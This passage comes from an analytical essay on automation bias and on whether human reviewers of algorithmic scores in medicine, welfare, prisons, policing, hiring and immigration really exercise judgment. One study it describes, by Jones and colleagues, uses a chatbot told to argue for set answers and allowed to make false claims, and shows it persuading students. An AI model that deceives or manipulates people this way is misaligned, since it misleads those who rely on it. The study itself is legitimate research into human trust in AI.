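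Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given the flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. The statistically adjusted gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases for physicians given the flawed recommendations and 90.5% for the others.

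These physicians could reject the advice, had been trained in its limitations, and had other sources to consult and more than twelve minutes per case. They would have met most of the formal criteria that regulators set for a reviewer. Using the AI was optional, though about 70% of them used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Researchers have since tried to protect physicians from planted errors, for example with the accuracy cues tested in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

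The 14-point gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from good advice, because the comparison group received correct advice. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects. The gap is also an average over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the physicians handled the other three as well as the comparison group did, the gap on the misleading cases was about twice as large.

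Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias by comparing experts' judgments with and without AI. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. The AI improved their results overall, but about 7% of the time it led them to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one. Time limits on half of the images did not make these reversals more frequent, but they made the resulting errors larger because the experts relied more on the AI. On average, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did.

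Jones and colleagues studied whether people learn from a machine's mistakes. In their first experiment, 123 students answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers had told the chatbot which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer. Among students for whom the chatbot had been wrong on all of the first four questions, 61% still ended up agreeing with it on the fifth, compared with the roughly 40% the researchers expected by chance.

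The result is extreme because the researchers had picked a final question on which each student felt unsure, and the chatbot was meant to persuade. Students resisted better when they felt confident. On the earlier questions, the success rate of the chatbot that was always wrong fell from 56% to 35% as students learned of its mistakes.

The second experiment is closer to a loan officer's situation, because the students never learned the correct answers. They followed an always-wrong chatbot 48% of the time and an always-right one 38% of the time. They had no way to tell the two apart. A loan officer finds out whether the borrowers she approves default, but never whether an applicant she refused would have repaid. If the score is too harsh on people like the woman with 41 points, the officer won't learn that from experience.

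AI advice can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. Across five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice that was usually wrong almost stopped participants from saying they didn't know. When they earned nothing for accuracy, they answered more questions than people without AI and felt more confident, but were right about a third as often. Paying for correct answers made participants consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but they still said "I don't know" much less often than people without it.

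GPT-4o is now an old model, as is GPT-4.5, which Jones and colleagues used. That matters less than it might seem, because the researchers decided when the advice would be wrong and studied how people responded. Newer models make fewer errors, which helps users but may make the remaining errors harder to catch. An earlier review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

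### When people reject good advice

Clinicians in the ear study initially disagreed with the software's recommendation in 499 of 1,300 assessments. When they then accepted it (395 cases), their final diagnosis was right 95.9% of the time, compared with 31.7% when they rejected it (104 cases). Deferring to this software would have been justified, and a clinic that pushed its staff to reject the recommendations more often would probably have made more wrong diagnoses.

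Other medical studies also suggest that people can lose accuracy by ignoring a machine. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looking for signs of disease in the oesophagus disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, in which those who could use a language model scored 76% and those who could not scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Such a small gain from access to a more accurate model is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply follow the machine's advice.

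Kahn and colleagues reported that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias among their 236 cadets and 702 members of the public. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and rejected correct advice in 44.4%, compared with 9.0% and 45.1% for the public. The rejection rates are probably too high. Only about half of the recommendations were correct, so rejecting correct advice in 45% of all trials would mean rejecting around nine in ten correct recommendations. That seems possible only if the count includes people who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

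The researchers estimated that 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the public would follow wrong advice, after adjusting for differences such as age and AI experience. They suggest that military training helps. But they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were much better at the task in practice rounds, so the study cannot show that training caused the difference.

Expertise gives some protection against automation bias, but how much varies widely. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. By contrast, *Clinicians’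 Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* cites a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists who relied mostly on themselves rather than on AI. The citing paper's own participants, mainly nurses judging short written cases, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations.

The type of task may explain part of this variation. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Those four all involved experts doing the kind of task they do at work. Many of the studies that found strong effects used paid online workers who knew little about the subject and had reason to finish quickly. Most also asked participants for predictions, such as whether an offender would commit another crime. Predictions, including loan decisions, are harder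 to check than a diagnosis from an image because the outcome has not happened yet.

Laboratory studies may also overstate automation bias in ordinary work, where errors are rarer and not deliberately inserted. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, in which a chatbot assisted with some patients' consultations. The researchers compared physicians' notes with and without the chatbot and found no sign that physicians were copying its assessments. This comparison could still miss harm from automation bias if a wrong assessment changed the physician's mind for only a small number of patients.

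## How reviewers behave when they decide about people

Most participants in those experiments knew that nobody would suffer if they were wrong. Job centres, prisons and police forces keep records of many real decisions made by the staff responsible for them, but like the bank's records, these rarely show whether staff were right to agree.

### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles according to their "employment potential". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe the procedure in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Software scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age, education and length of unemployment, came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 after interviewing the person. The score determined the person's profile, which determined what help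 they could apply for. People in the third profile, about a third of the unemployed, were excluded from all the regular programmes and could not appeal.

Counsellors could change a profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases. They knew about the option, since 49.3% of them had used it at least once. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, so 0.58% comes to one or two changes per caseload.

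The software made it easier to agree than to disagree. A counsellor who changed a profile was supposed to type in a justification, and the program displayed a warning that it recorded all changes, which the ministry could then check. Accepting the profile required no justification. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, also found that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. The ministry's training materials told counsellors they might step in when a person's attitude and answers did not match. The ministry therefore encouraged counsellors to doubt the unemployed person rather than the software.

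The counsellors also had little time. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors skipped some of the questions.

All this suggests strong deference, but the 0.58% does not capture a lot of human judgment. Counsellors influenced the profile before the software calculated it, by choosing the prepared answers closest to what the person had said. The ministry advised them not to show people the list. One question, about obstacles to finding work, had 22 possible answers, none of which was homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor explained that for homeless people she chose "too much competition" if she thought employers would object to the missing address, and a lack of job-seeking skills if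 the problem was hygiene. Another approach was to ensure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. A counsellor who expects a certain profile can pick answers that produce it, and the system then records that she agreed with it.

This kind of judgment gave the unemployed person little protection, because nobody outside the interview could see it and the person could not correct an answer without knowing what the counsellor had ticked. The override rate does not capture this judgment, since it measures only what counsellors did after the score appeared.

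*How Context Matters*, a later study of the same Polish system, argues that research on oversight has focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected the reviewer's circumstances. It identifies four types of factor that affect whether staff can oversee a system: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the Polish government decided to scrap the profiling by December 2019, after criticism from campaigners, judges and a human rights watchdog.

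### Risk scores in Spanish prisons and police stations

Catalonia's prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate risks such as a prisoner reoffending, becoming violent or breaking the conditions of temporary leave. Staff enter what they know about the prisoner, and a fixed statistical formula returns a risk level. The short version uses 10 items, while the full version uses 43 and rates the risk as low, medium or high. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, about 750 people worked with the tool every day, including 100 "validators" who decided whether the data their colleagues had entered matched the risk level.

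The staff member preparing the report may change the level if it seems wrong. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, told AlgorithmWatch that the algorithm's result matched the validators' decision "in 95% of cases, if not more". In *RisCanvi*, an El País article, Pascual (2021) reported him as saying that staff change the result in only 1% of cases. The two statements are compatible, but both are an official's estimates given to journalists.

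According to Euronews (2024), a judge makes the final decision on parole after receiving a report on the prisoner that includes RisCanvi's conclusions. Camps's figures do not cover what judges do with the report. He described RisCanvi's result as guidance and said that a high risk does not keep someone in prison. A psychologist in the prison service told Pascual that a high risk may instead lead to a shorter leave or an electronic tag.

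Catalan staff have more power than the prison officer in the AEPD's parole example, who could change neither the prediction nor the decision. They hardly ever override the tool, which may be sensible. The computer scientist Castillo Ocaranza found it about as accurate as human experts and more lenient, so if staff overrode it more often, they might make just as many mistakes and keep more people in prison.

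But comparable accuracy does not mean high accuracy. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of RisCanvi, found that the full version gives a randomly chosen prisoner who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen prisoner who did not about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only 19% of the prisoners who reoffended had received a high-risk rating. The short version had not rated any of the prisoners who breached their sentence conditions as high risk. The auditors explain that the cut-off points favour avoiding false alarms, which inevitably means missing many cases.

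Two assessors with this much room for error, working separately, would be unlikely to reach the same risk level 99 times out of 100. The validators probably agree with the algorithm this often because they start from its result and check that the data fit it. This check can catch a wrong entry, but it won't reveal that the formula has underestimated a particular prisoner's risk unless the validator also considers the prisoner separately.

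Spain's police use a different tool, VioGén, when a woman reports violence by a current or former partner. It rates the risk of further violence, and the rating determines how the police protect her, from occasional discreet checks at the lowest scores to an alarm button at the highest. Officers may raise the rating if they see a greater risk, as AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* explains. They cannot lower it, so an officer who thinks a rating is too high will appear in the statistics as agreeing with it.

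Several accounts report that officers keep the automatic rating in 95% of cases, but they may all rest on the same evidence. AlgorithmWatch takes the figure from a 2014 study, and Eticas (2024), an organisation that audits algorithms, credits it to Zurita Bayona's work of that year. A decade later, officials gave The New York Times a figure of about 95%, in an article The Star reprinted as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Either police behaviour has been stable or people are still quoting the old number. An account of the Eticas audit on the AI Incident Database adds that officers raise the rating even less often when they feel overworked. If so, some of their agreement is unrelated to the quality of the rating.

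According to the article, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported being harmed again. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the women had a negligible or low rating. The great majority of women in the system have one of those two ratings, so many of the killings would involve women with those ratings even if the ratings were fairly good. The figures don't show how many of the 55 files contained something that should have made an officer raise the rating. An officer's intervention still matters, because it is the only way to correct a rating that is too low for a particular woman.

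Prisons and police forces in the EU come under a separate law enforcement directive, which has its own version of the rule on automated decisions, but the same difficulty arises under both laws. Alejandro Huergo, a law professor, told AlgorithmWatch that Article 22 has "a big hole" for systems like RisCanvi, whose output the administration considers but is not bound by. *El Estado algorítmico*, a legal study of both Spanish tools, concludes that the human oversight required by the EU's AI Act is ineffective in practice. It relies on legal sources, technical assessments and official documents, so it is better evidence about the rules than about what individual officers do.

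### Experiments on hiring, lending and public decisions

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants decided about teachers' contracts with the help of a prediction that conflicted with other information about the teachers, and they could all reject the prediction. Some believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from a human expert.

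In the first experiment, with 605 people, the algorithm's advice had no more influence than the expert's. The second, with 904 people, had the same result but also found selective adherence: participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither a preference for the algorithm nor selective adherence.

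The civil servants took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm while wrongly pursuing parents for fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the scandal's effect from other differences between civil servants and the public. Only one of the two experiments that looked for selective adherence found it, and its participants were not officials.

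Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias, but they compared advice from a machine with the same advice from a person. If people trust both too much, that comparison shows no difference. The harm to a teacher who loses her job because of such trust is much the same, even if the school would have trusted a consultant just as readily.

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) tested people closer to the bank employee in the loan example. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. One version of the system discriminated, and another was programmed to be fair. The professionals could reject the recommendations, but they were as likely to follow the discriminatory version as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

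Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, but participants' own prejudices still affected them. The reviewers therefore do not seem to have simply obeyed the system, since they added bias of their own, but they also did not filter out the system's bias. Discrimination is also hard to spot in a single case, because each recommendation may look reasonable until someone compares it with the others. In interviews afterwards, participants said that they put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

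### When staff depart from the score

The best evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's mistakes comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which reports the county should investigate. A tool shows them a risk score based on administrative data about the people involved. For a time the software miscalculated some of the data, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out what the scores should have been.

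Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Needing approval is a greater obstacle than typing a justification, as the Polish counsellors had to, so these staff had less formal authority than many reviewers who defer.

Staff probably departed more often from the wrong scores because they had information besides the score. They had spoken to the person making the report and heard what had happened to the child. If the caller had described a serious injury and the score was low, the conflict was obvious. The bank employee who sees only the data behind the applicant's 41 points has no comparable information unless she telephones the applicant. The study doesn't show that staff caught every error, and they may still have followed many wrong scores.

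American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial have full authority to override an algorithm's recommendation, and they often do. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found signs that these successful judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to striking events.

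Both American studies contradict the idea that people usually follow a machine's recommendations, but they reach different conclusions about the value of overriding them. A judge who overrides at random is certainly involved in the decision and is not deferring to the algorithm, but most defendants would have been at least as well off with its recommendation. Frequent overrides are evidence of human influence, and showing that the influence helps requires separate evidence about outcomes.

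### Recruiters who read only the best candidates

In March 2026 the ICO published a review of more than 30 employers that use automated tools in recruitment. According to its chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, most of the employers believed that their tools only supported decisions. The tools typically gave each candidate a score for suitability or "fit", and the employers told hiring managers to review the scores and select by hand who would go on to the next stage.

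The evidence the ICO saw suggested that, in practice, the employers were making solely automated decisions. Managers faced large numbers of applications and were often unlikely to look at the scores or answers of people near the bottom. The employers could not consistently show how they had prevented managers from relying too heavily on the scores.

The report describes a manager who sees each candidate's answers and an overall rating of red, amber or green. She has been trained to review all the scores, but she looks at the green candidates first, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated decisions.

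The manager's formal position doesn't explain this result. She had the authority to select any candidate, could read every answer, and had been taught the right thing to do. She would probably have performed well with the green candidates, whose answers she did weigh. She was meaningfully involved in some decisions but not others, although her powers were the same throughout the recruitment round.

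She also doesn't need any particular faith in the tool to behave this way. Suppose she has 300 applications and ten interview slots, and 40 candidates are green. She can fill the slots from the green group without reading the other 260 files. The rating determines whose files she reads first, and the slots are gone by the time she reaches the red candidates, so reading their answers carefully would not help them, however good the answers were.

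For data protection purposes, this puts human attention in the wrong place. Rejected candidates need the right to contest the decision more than those who get an interview, but an employer who believes that a manager decided will not tell them they have it. The ICO expects employers either to provide the safeguards for automated decisions or to ensure that a person is meaningfully involved in every decision about every candidate. In its example of a process that passes, the recruiter reviews all the scores and answers, and can consult other material such as CVs, before deciding on each person.

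The ICO does not say how many managers behaved like the one in its example. It also did not test whether the candidates marked red were unsuitable, so the tool may have sorted them correctly. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals, run by a company that sells background checks, in which 37% said they had fully automated rejections.

The Dutch government has looked at the same issue mainly by asking the organisations concerned. Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025), in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, studied public bodies that use software to choose which applications or people to check. They sent a questionnaire to 86 organisations, 36 of which completed it, and held group discussions with 11. Many of the bodies said that a person's selection or risk score did not affect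 how staff then handled the case.

On that account, Article 22 would not apply to these tools. But Drouen and colleagues did not examine how staff used them in practice, and some of the organisations were still finding out which tools they had. The British employers had also said that their managers made the decisions, but the ICO reached a different view after examining the evidence. A Dutch official who opens a file knowing that software has flagged it as risky could easily read it with more suspicion, possibly without the official or the employer noticing.

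### How common deference is

These studies do not give a general rate of deference. The lowest override rates come from Poland and Spain, where the figures often came from the ministry or justice department that ran the system. Those rates reflect justified reliance and judgments that staff had made earlier, as well as deference. The American studies show that staff can depart from scores often. Still, deference seems common when reviewers handle many similar cases quickly, especially when the person has a poor score. The ICO's report is the most direct evidence for this, because the regulator looked at how managers treated different candidates instead of only counting how often they agreed with the system.

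Many decisions probably depend on such a reviewer. According to Bank of England figures quoted by the ICO, 55% of AI applications in British financial firms in 2024 involved automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. In much of the rest, a person presumably has some part in the decision, but the figures don't show how large.

Formal authority explains little of the variation between these settings. The Polish counsellors, Catalan prison staff, hiring managers and American judges could all change the result. The Allegheny staff sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to do so, yet they departed from the scores more often when the scores were wrong. They had a separate account of the case and a reason to listen to it, which the Polish counsellors mostly lacked. The counsellors did speak to the unemployed person, but they had 20 seconds per question and a form with no place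 for some of the answers.

Workload and the effort of disagreeing also matter, although the evidence for them is weaker. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska give the required written justification as one reason counsellors rarely changed a profile, and the Eticas account links overwork to fewer corrections by the police. Neither source compares similar reviewers with and without the obstacle. The supervisor's approval required in Allegheny shows that an obstacle need not stop people who have strong grounds to disagree.

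Finally, whether a reviewer notices an error depends a lot on what kind of error it is. A wrong score for one child can conflict with what the caller has just described. A hiring system that slightly favours men creates no such conflict in any single application, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed it as readily as the fair one. A reviewer could therefore pass on that bias even while giving every application her full attention.

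## Whether the legal criteria can detect a deferential reviewer

The hiring manager in the ICO's report weighed some candidates' answers and barely looked at others. An inspector who checked only her authority, access and training would have found no difference between the two groups of cases.

A criterion helps detect deference only if reviewers who defer fail it more often than reviewers who assess the case themselves. An organisation grants authority, access and training before any case arrives, usually to a whole team at once. A reviewer who defers and a colleague who assesses every case can therefore have identical permissions and certificates, and formal criteria alone cannot distinguish them.

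The conclusion is slightly too strong, because some formal criteria do help identify deferential reviewers. Suppose 100 loan officers work at several banks and 40 of them defer to the score. All 100 may override it, so confirming their authority doesn't help an inspector tell which officers defer. Suppose the inspector also checks whether each officer has at least ten minutes per file. Of the 40 who defer, 20 have less than that, compared with 12 of the other 60. Then 20 of the 68 officers who pass this check defer (29%), compared with 20 of the 32 who fail it (63%).

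In this example, the check on time works because officers who are short of time defer more often. But it can only distinguish between teams with different workloads. If everyone in one bank has the same number of files, they all pass or all fail. The check also can't distinguish between two files handled by the same officer.

Regulators could reply that they offered the formal criteria only as necessary conditions, and that failing one can settle the matter. The prison officer in the AEPD's example fails simply because he lacks authority, which an inspector can establish without watching him work. This justifies having formal criteria, but it leaves open what an inspector should conclude when a reviewer meets them all, as will usually happen.

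Regulators could also point out that their guidance contains conduct criteria, which a deferential reviewer fails by definition because she has not considered the relevant data. The argument against formal criteria does not apply to conduct criteria, but someone still has to find out what the reviewer did. Even a perfect record of her conduct would not reveal one kind of automation bias, because an employee who reads the whole file and then gives the score too much weight has considered everything she was supposed to.

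### Authority

When a reviewer overrides a machine output, the records show a decision that differs from the output. When the reviewer follows the output, the records show no such difference, so an employee who thought hard about lending to the woman with 41 points and decided against it may leave the same file as one who never considered lending to her.

Past use of the power is indirect evidence. Almost half of the Polish counsellors had changed a profile, so the power did not exist only on paper, but this doesn't show how any counsellor treated the profiles she left alone.

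Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that authority to override an algorithm has been a poor safeguard even where officials clearly have it. London police officers checking matches from a live facial recognition system did not have to accept them, yet they judged three times as many matches correct as actually were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but several studies found that they did so to detain people the tool recommended releasing. Judges were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

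An inspector who looked for overrides would find few in London and many in the American courts, but would not learn from this where officials decided better. Green acknowledges the Allegheny study, in which staff caught many wrong scores, but contrasts it with a study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgments worse.

### The Home Office's immigration tool

A review procedure can make one answer easier to give than the other without reducing the reviewer's authority. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool applies rules to immigration records and recommends which action staff should consider next. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation.

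Privacy International, a campaign group, spent a year obtaining documents about the tool through freedom of information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must give an explanation for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one, and they have more time to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that these rules, together with targets and case backlogs, push officials towards accepting.

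The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), which settled a dispute over what the Home Office had to disclose, records the department's account of the tool. The Home Office said that the tool only makes recommendations, that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them, and that staff are encouraged to reject a recommendation if the action is inappropriate. It also said that accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action, because an official must still enter it in the casework system, and that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect an irregular migrant.

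Both accounts could be true. Suppose an official has full authority to reject the software's recommendations, but needs four minutes to write an explanation each time she does. If she handles 60 recommendations a day and doubts 15 of them, rejecting all 15 takes an hour, while accepting them takes no writing. She therefore has a reason to accept them even if nobody has told her to and she doesn't trust the software much.

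The rule on explanations also requires a written reason only when an official disagrees with the tool, so the records may not explain decisions in which she deferred to it. In Privacy International's announcement of a later complaint, lawyers for people affected by the tool objected to the lack of detail in Home Office records and said officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons. The department could fill this gap by requiring a short reason whether officials accept or reject a recommendation, or by asking them to explain a random sample of their acceptances.

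It is unclear how strongly the procedure steers officials. Privacy International is an advocacy group and was working from partly redacted documents. Estimating the effect would require knowing how many recommendations officials accept, how many of those were wrong, and ideally what happens when officials must explain accepting a recommendation as well as rejecting one.

The two sides also disagree about what the tool does. Privacy International found that the training materials refer to recommendations on bail conditions, returns and cases under the settlement scheme for EU citizens. The Home Office says that IPIC does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail, and only suggests which case a caseworker should take forward. The Information Commissioner agreed with the Home Office that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool. But he was deciding whether the Home Office could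 withhold information, not whether it complied with Article 22, and the explanation he accepted consisted largely of statements about what staff may do and what their guides tell them.

Even on the Home Office's description, the software acts before the official does. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) discusses triage systems that determine the type or quality of human judgement a case receives. Its point also applies to a prioritised list of recommendations, because officials can reject what is on the list but have no reason to consider a person the rules ranked far down. Managers can refine the list to suit their priorities, but records of acceptances and rejections still cover only the recommendations that officials dealt with.

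On 18 August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool that is used to review the electronic tagging of migrants. According to *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, the Home Office's human review is inadequate and may in some cases result in solely automated decisions, in breach of Article 22(1). The group's summary of the complaint lists no outcome.

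### Access to data and explanations

A deferential reviewer can have access to the same file as an independent one, just as the students in the flight simulation had access to correct readings that some of them ignored. Access could still be useful if it made reviewers less likely to follow wrong outputs.

Green cites experiments in which explaining an algorithm's output did not help people make better use of its predictions. In some, explanations led people to put more trust in wrong recommendations. In one, trust rose even when the explanation had no basis in how the algorithm worked. Showing people how a model worked made them worse at detecting and correcting its errors.

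In the loan example, suppose the software explains the score of 41 by reporting that late payments took 17 points off. This may describe the calculation accurately, but it doesn't help the employee judge whether late payments from two years ago make this applicant a bad risk now. If the bank requires a written reason for each refusal, she can copy the software's and write "refused because of late payments", which is specific and sounds like the result of an assessment. An explanation meant to support her review may therefore make an unreviewed refusal look better documented.

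The experiments Green cites date from 2021 or earlier. Current systems can answer follow-up questions, which might help a reviewer find an error. But the chatbots in the experiments by Jones and colleagues also explained their answers in conversation, and students often ended up agreeing with a wrong answer. Questioning a system about its output is useful only if the reviewer can check the replies.

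Independent information about the applicant, such as a statement showing that she repaid a debt or a telephone call about her stay in hospital, could reveal that a score is misleading. Legal researchers in the automation bias project at FernUniversität in Hagen treat the ability to verify an output as a minimum requirement for human oversight, which is more demanding than access to information. The bank would have to show that an employee could discover from the available information, in the time allowed, that a score of 41 was wrong. An inspector could test this with a few old files whose outcome is known, though these would not include refused applicants.

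### Training, time and accountability

Deferential and independent reviewers can both hold a training certificate, which proves only that they attended a course. The evidence that training changes behaviour is mixed. Green reads the older experiments as showing that training can reduce some aspects of automation bias without eliminating it. The trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan had no untrained group, so it can't show whether their course helped.

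Article 14(4)(b) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) warn that providers may treat this as a duty to include a notice, and they argue for a stricter reading under which the measures must work. They also warn that providers may design systems that encourage people to reject outputs too readily, harming those whom a correct output would have helped.

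Knowing about the bias would help the loan officer only if she could tell when it was affecting her. Green cites simulated decisions in which judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to a defendant's risk after seeing a risk score. People were often unaware that the score had changed how they decided. A reviewer who was unaware of this influence could honestly report that she had formed her own view.

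Time is a stronger criterion, since time limits made the pathologists' errors larger in the study by Rosbach and colleagues. *The Problem of the Automation Bias in the Public Sector* (2023) adds that the risk of automation bias rises where people routinely make many similar decisions, as in benefits administration. Volume matters for threshold rules because a single system can influence thousands of decisions that officials formally make themselves.

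Time spent on an individual case is also evidence of conduct, but a very short time is more conclusive than a long one. An employee who refused an applicant 20 seconds after opening a 30-page file cannot have read it, while one who took 15 minutes may have studied it or done something else. The time allowed per case shows only whether a proper review was possible.

There is some direct experimental evidence that accountability reduces automation bias. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. This does not show that every kind of accountability works. A loan officer who has to answer for defaults but never for refusals, for example, still has a reason to follow the score.

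Requiring written reasons is a common remedy, but Green lists written justification and supervisor approval for overrides among the measures that still needed evaluation. Requiring reasons only for overrides may increase deference, as the annotation experiment suggests. Requiring them for every decision would make agreeing as much work as disagreeing, though a reviewer who has already accepted the output can still write a justification afterwards.

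Reviewers could instead make a preliminary decision before they see the output. Green cites evidence that this can improve the joint result, and it also leaves a record. If the loan officer had entered her own estimate of 58 before seeing the score of 41, and then settled on 48, an inspector could see that the score had turned an approval into a refusal. The record would not show whether she was right to change her mind, and an employee in a hurry could enter a careless first estimate. But it would distinguish her from a colleague who had reached 48 independently, which the bank's rules on authority could not do.

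Better working conditions are therefore worth requiring even if they provide no evidence about individual reviewers. A bank that gives its staff enough time, holds them to account for accuracy and makes disagreement easy will probably have fewer deferential decisions, so the ICO and the AEPD can reasonably include such conditions in their guidance. But a lower risk of deference does not prove that a person assessed a particular case.

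### Green's case against human oversight policies

Green goes further, arguing that governments should stop relying on human oversight to make algorithms safe. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and material on two controversial kinds of risk assessment. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does, 14 stress that a human retains discretion, and seven require human involvement to be meaningful.

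Green finds the restrictions on solely automated decisions easiest to avoid. Read literally, they no longer apply once someone with a nominal role has approved the output. They also don't cover many of the systems that caused public protest, in areas such as criminal justice and child welfare, because a human already makes the final decision there. Policies that call for meaningful involvement close this loophole, but Green says none defines a standard for it. Under these policies, reviewers should be able to disagree with the system, understand it and avoid depending on it. He concludes that these conditions either don't improve decisions or are extremely hard to achieve.

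His explanation is that oversight policies give people a harder job than the one they had before. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to identify its wrong predictions, often without being able to see how the system reached them. Judging whether a score of 41 is right for an applicant can be harder than estimating her risk from scratch.

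Green also thinks the policies contradict themselves. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to show judges a score that may never change a sentence, and that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

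A similar tension exists in lending, where a bank buys a scoring system to change whom it lends to, then tells the regulator that its employees make the decisions. But the tension is less severe under Article 22, which allows the score some influence. A score can tip a few close cases while the employee decides most cases on other grounds. Green's objection is strongest against a court that accepts a risk score and then relies on the score having made no difference.

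Green's other main complaint is that human oversight protects the institution from blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline, although the department's leaders had chosen the technology. Green argues that oversight policies encourage this, since an agency can praise the algorithm when it works and blame the operator when it fails.

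Green proposes replacing human oversight as the main safeguard with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why it suits the task and produce evidence that staff can oversee it. Researchers would test how people work with the algorithm, first with members of the public and then with practitioners. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public or an elected body approved its report, and would then have to keep monitoring how staff used the algorithm.

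Unlike checks on authority, such experiments could detect deference. A bank could insert scores known to be wrong into a set of old files and count how many its employees followed. Deferential employees would fail this test more often than independent ones, which is the condition set at the start of this section. Employees who know they are being tested may read more carefully, and a good average would not prove that anyone read a particular applicant's file. But the test would still give a regulator better evidence about the bank's procedure than a training record.

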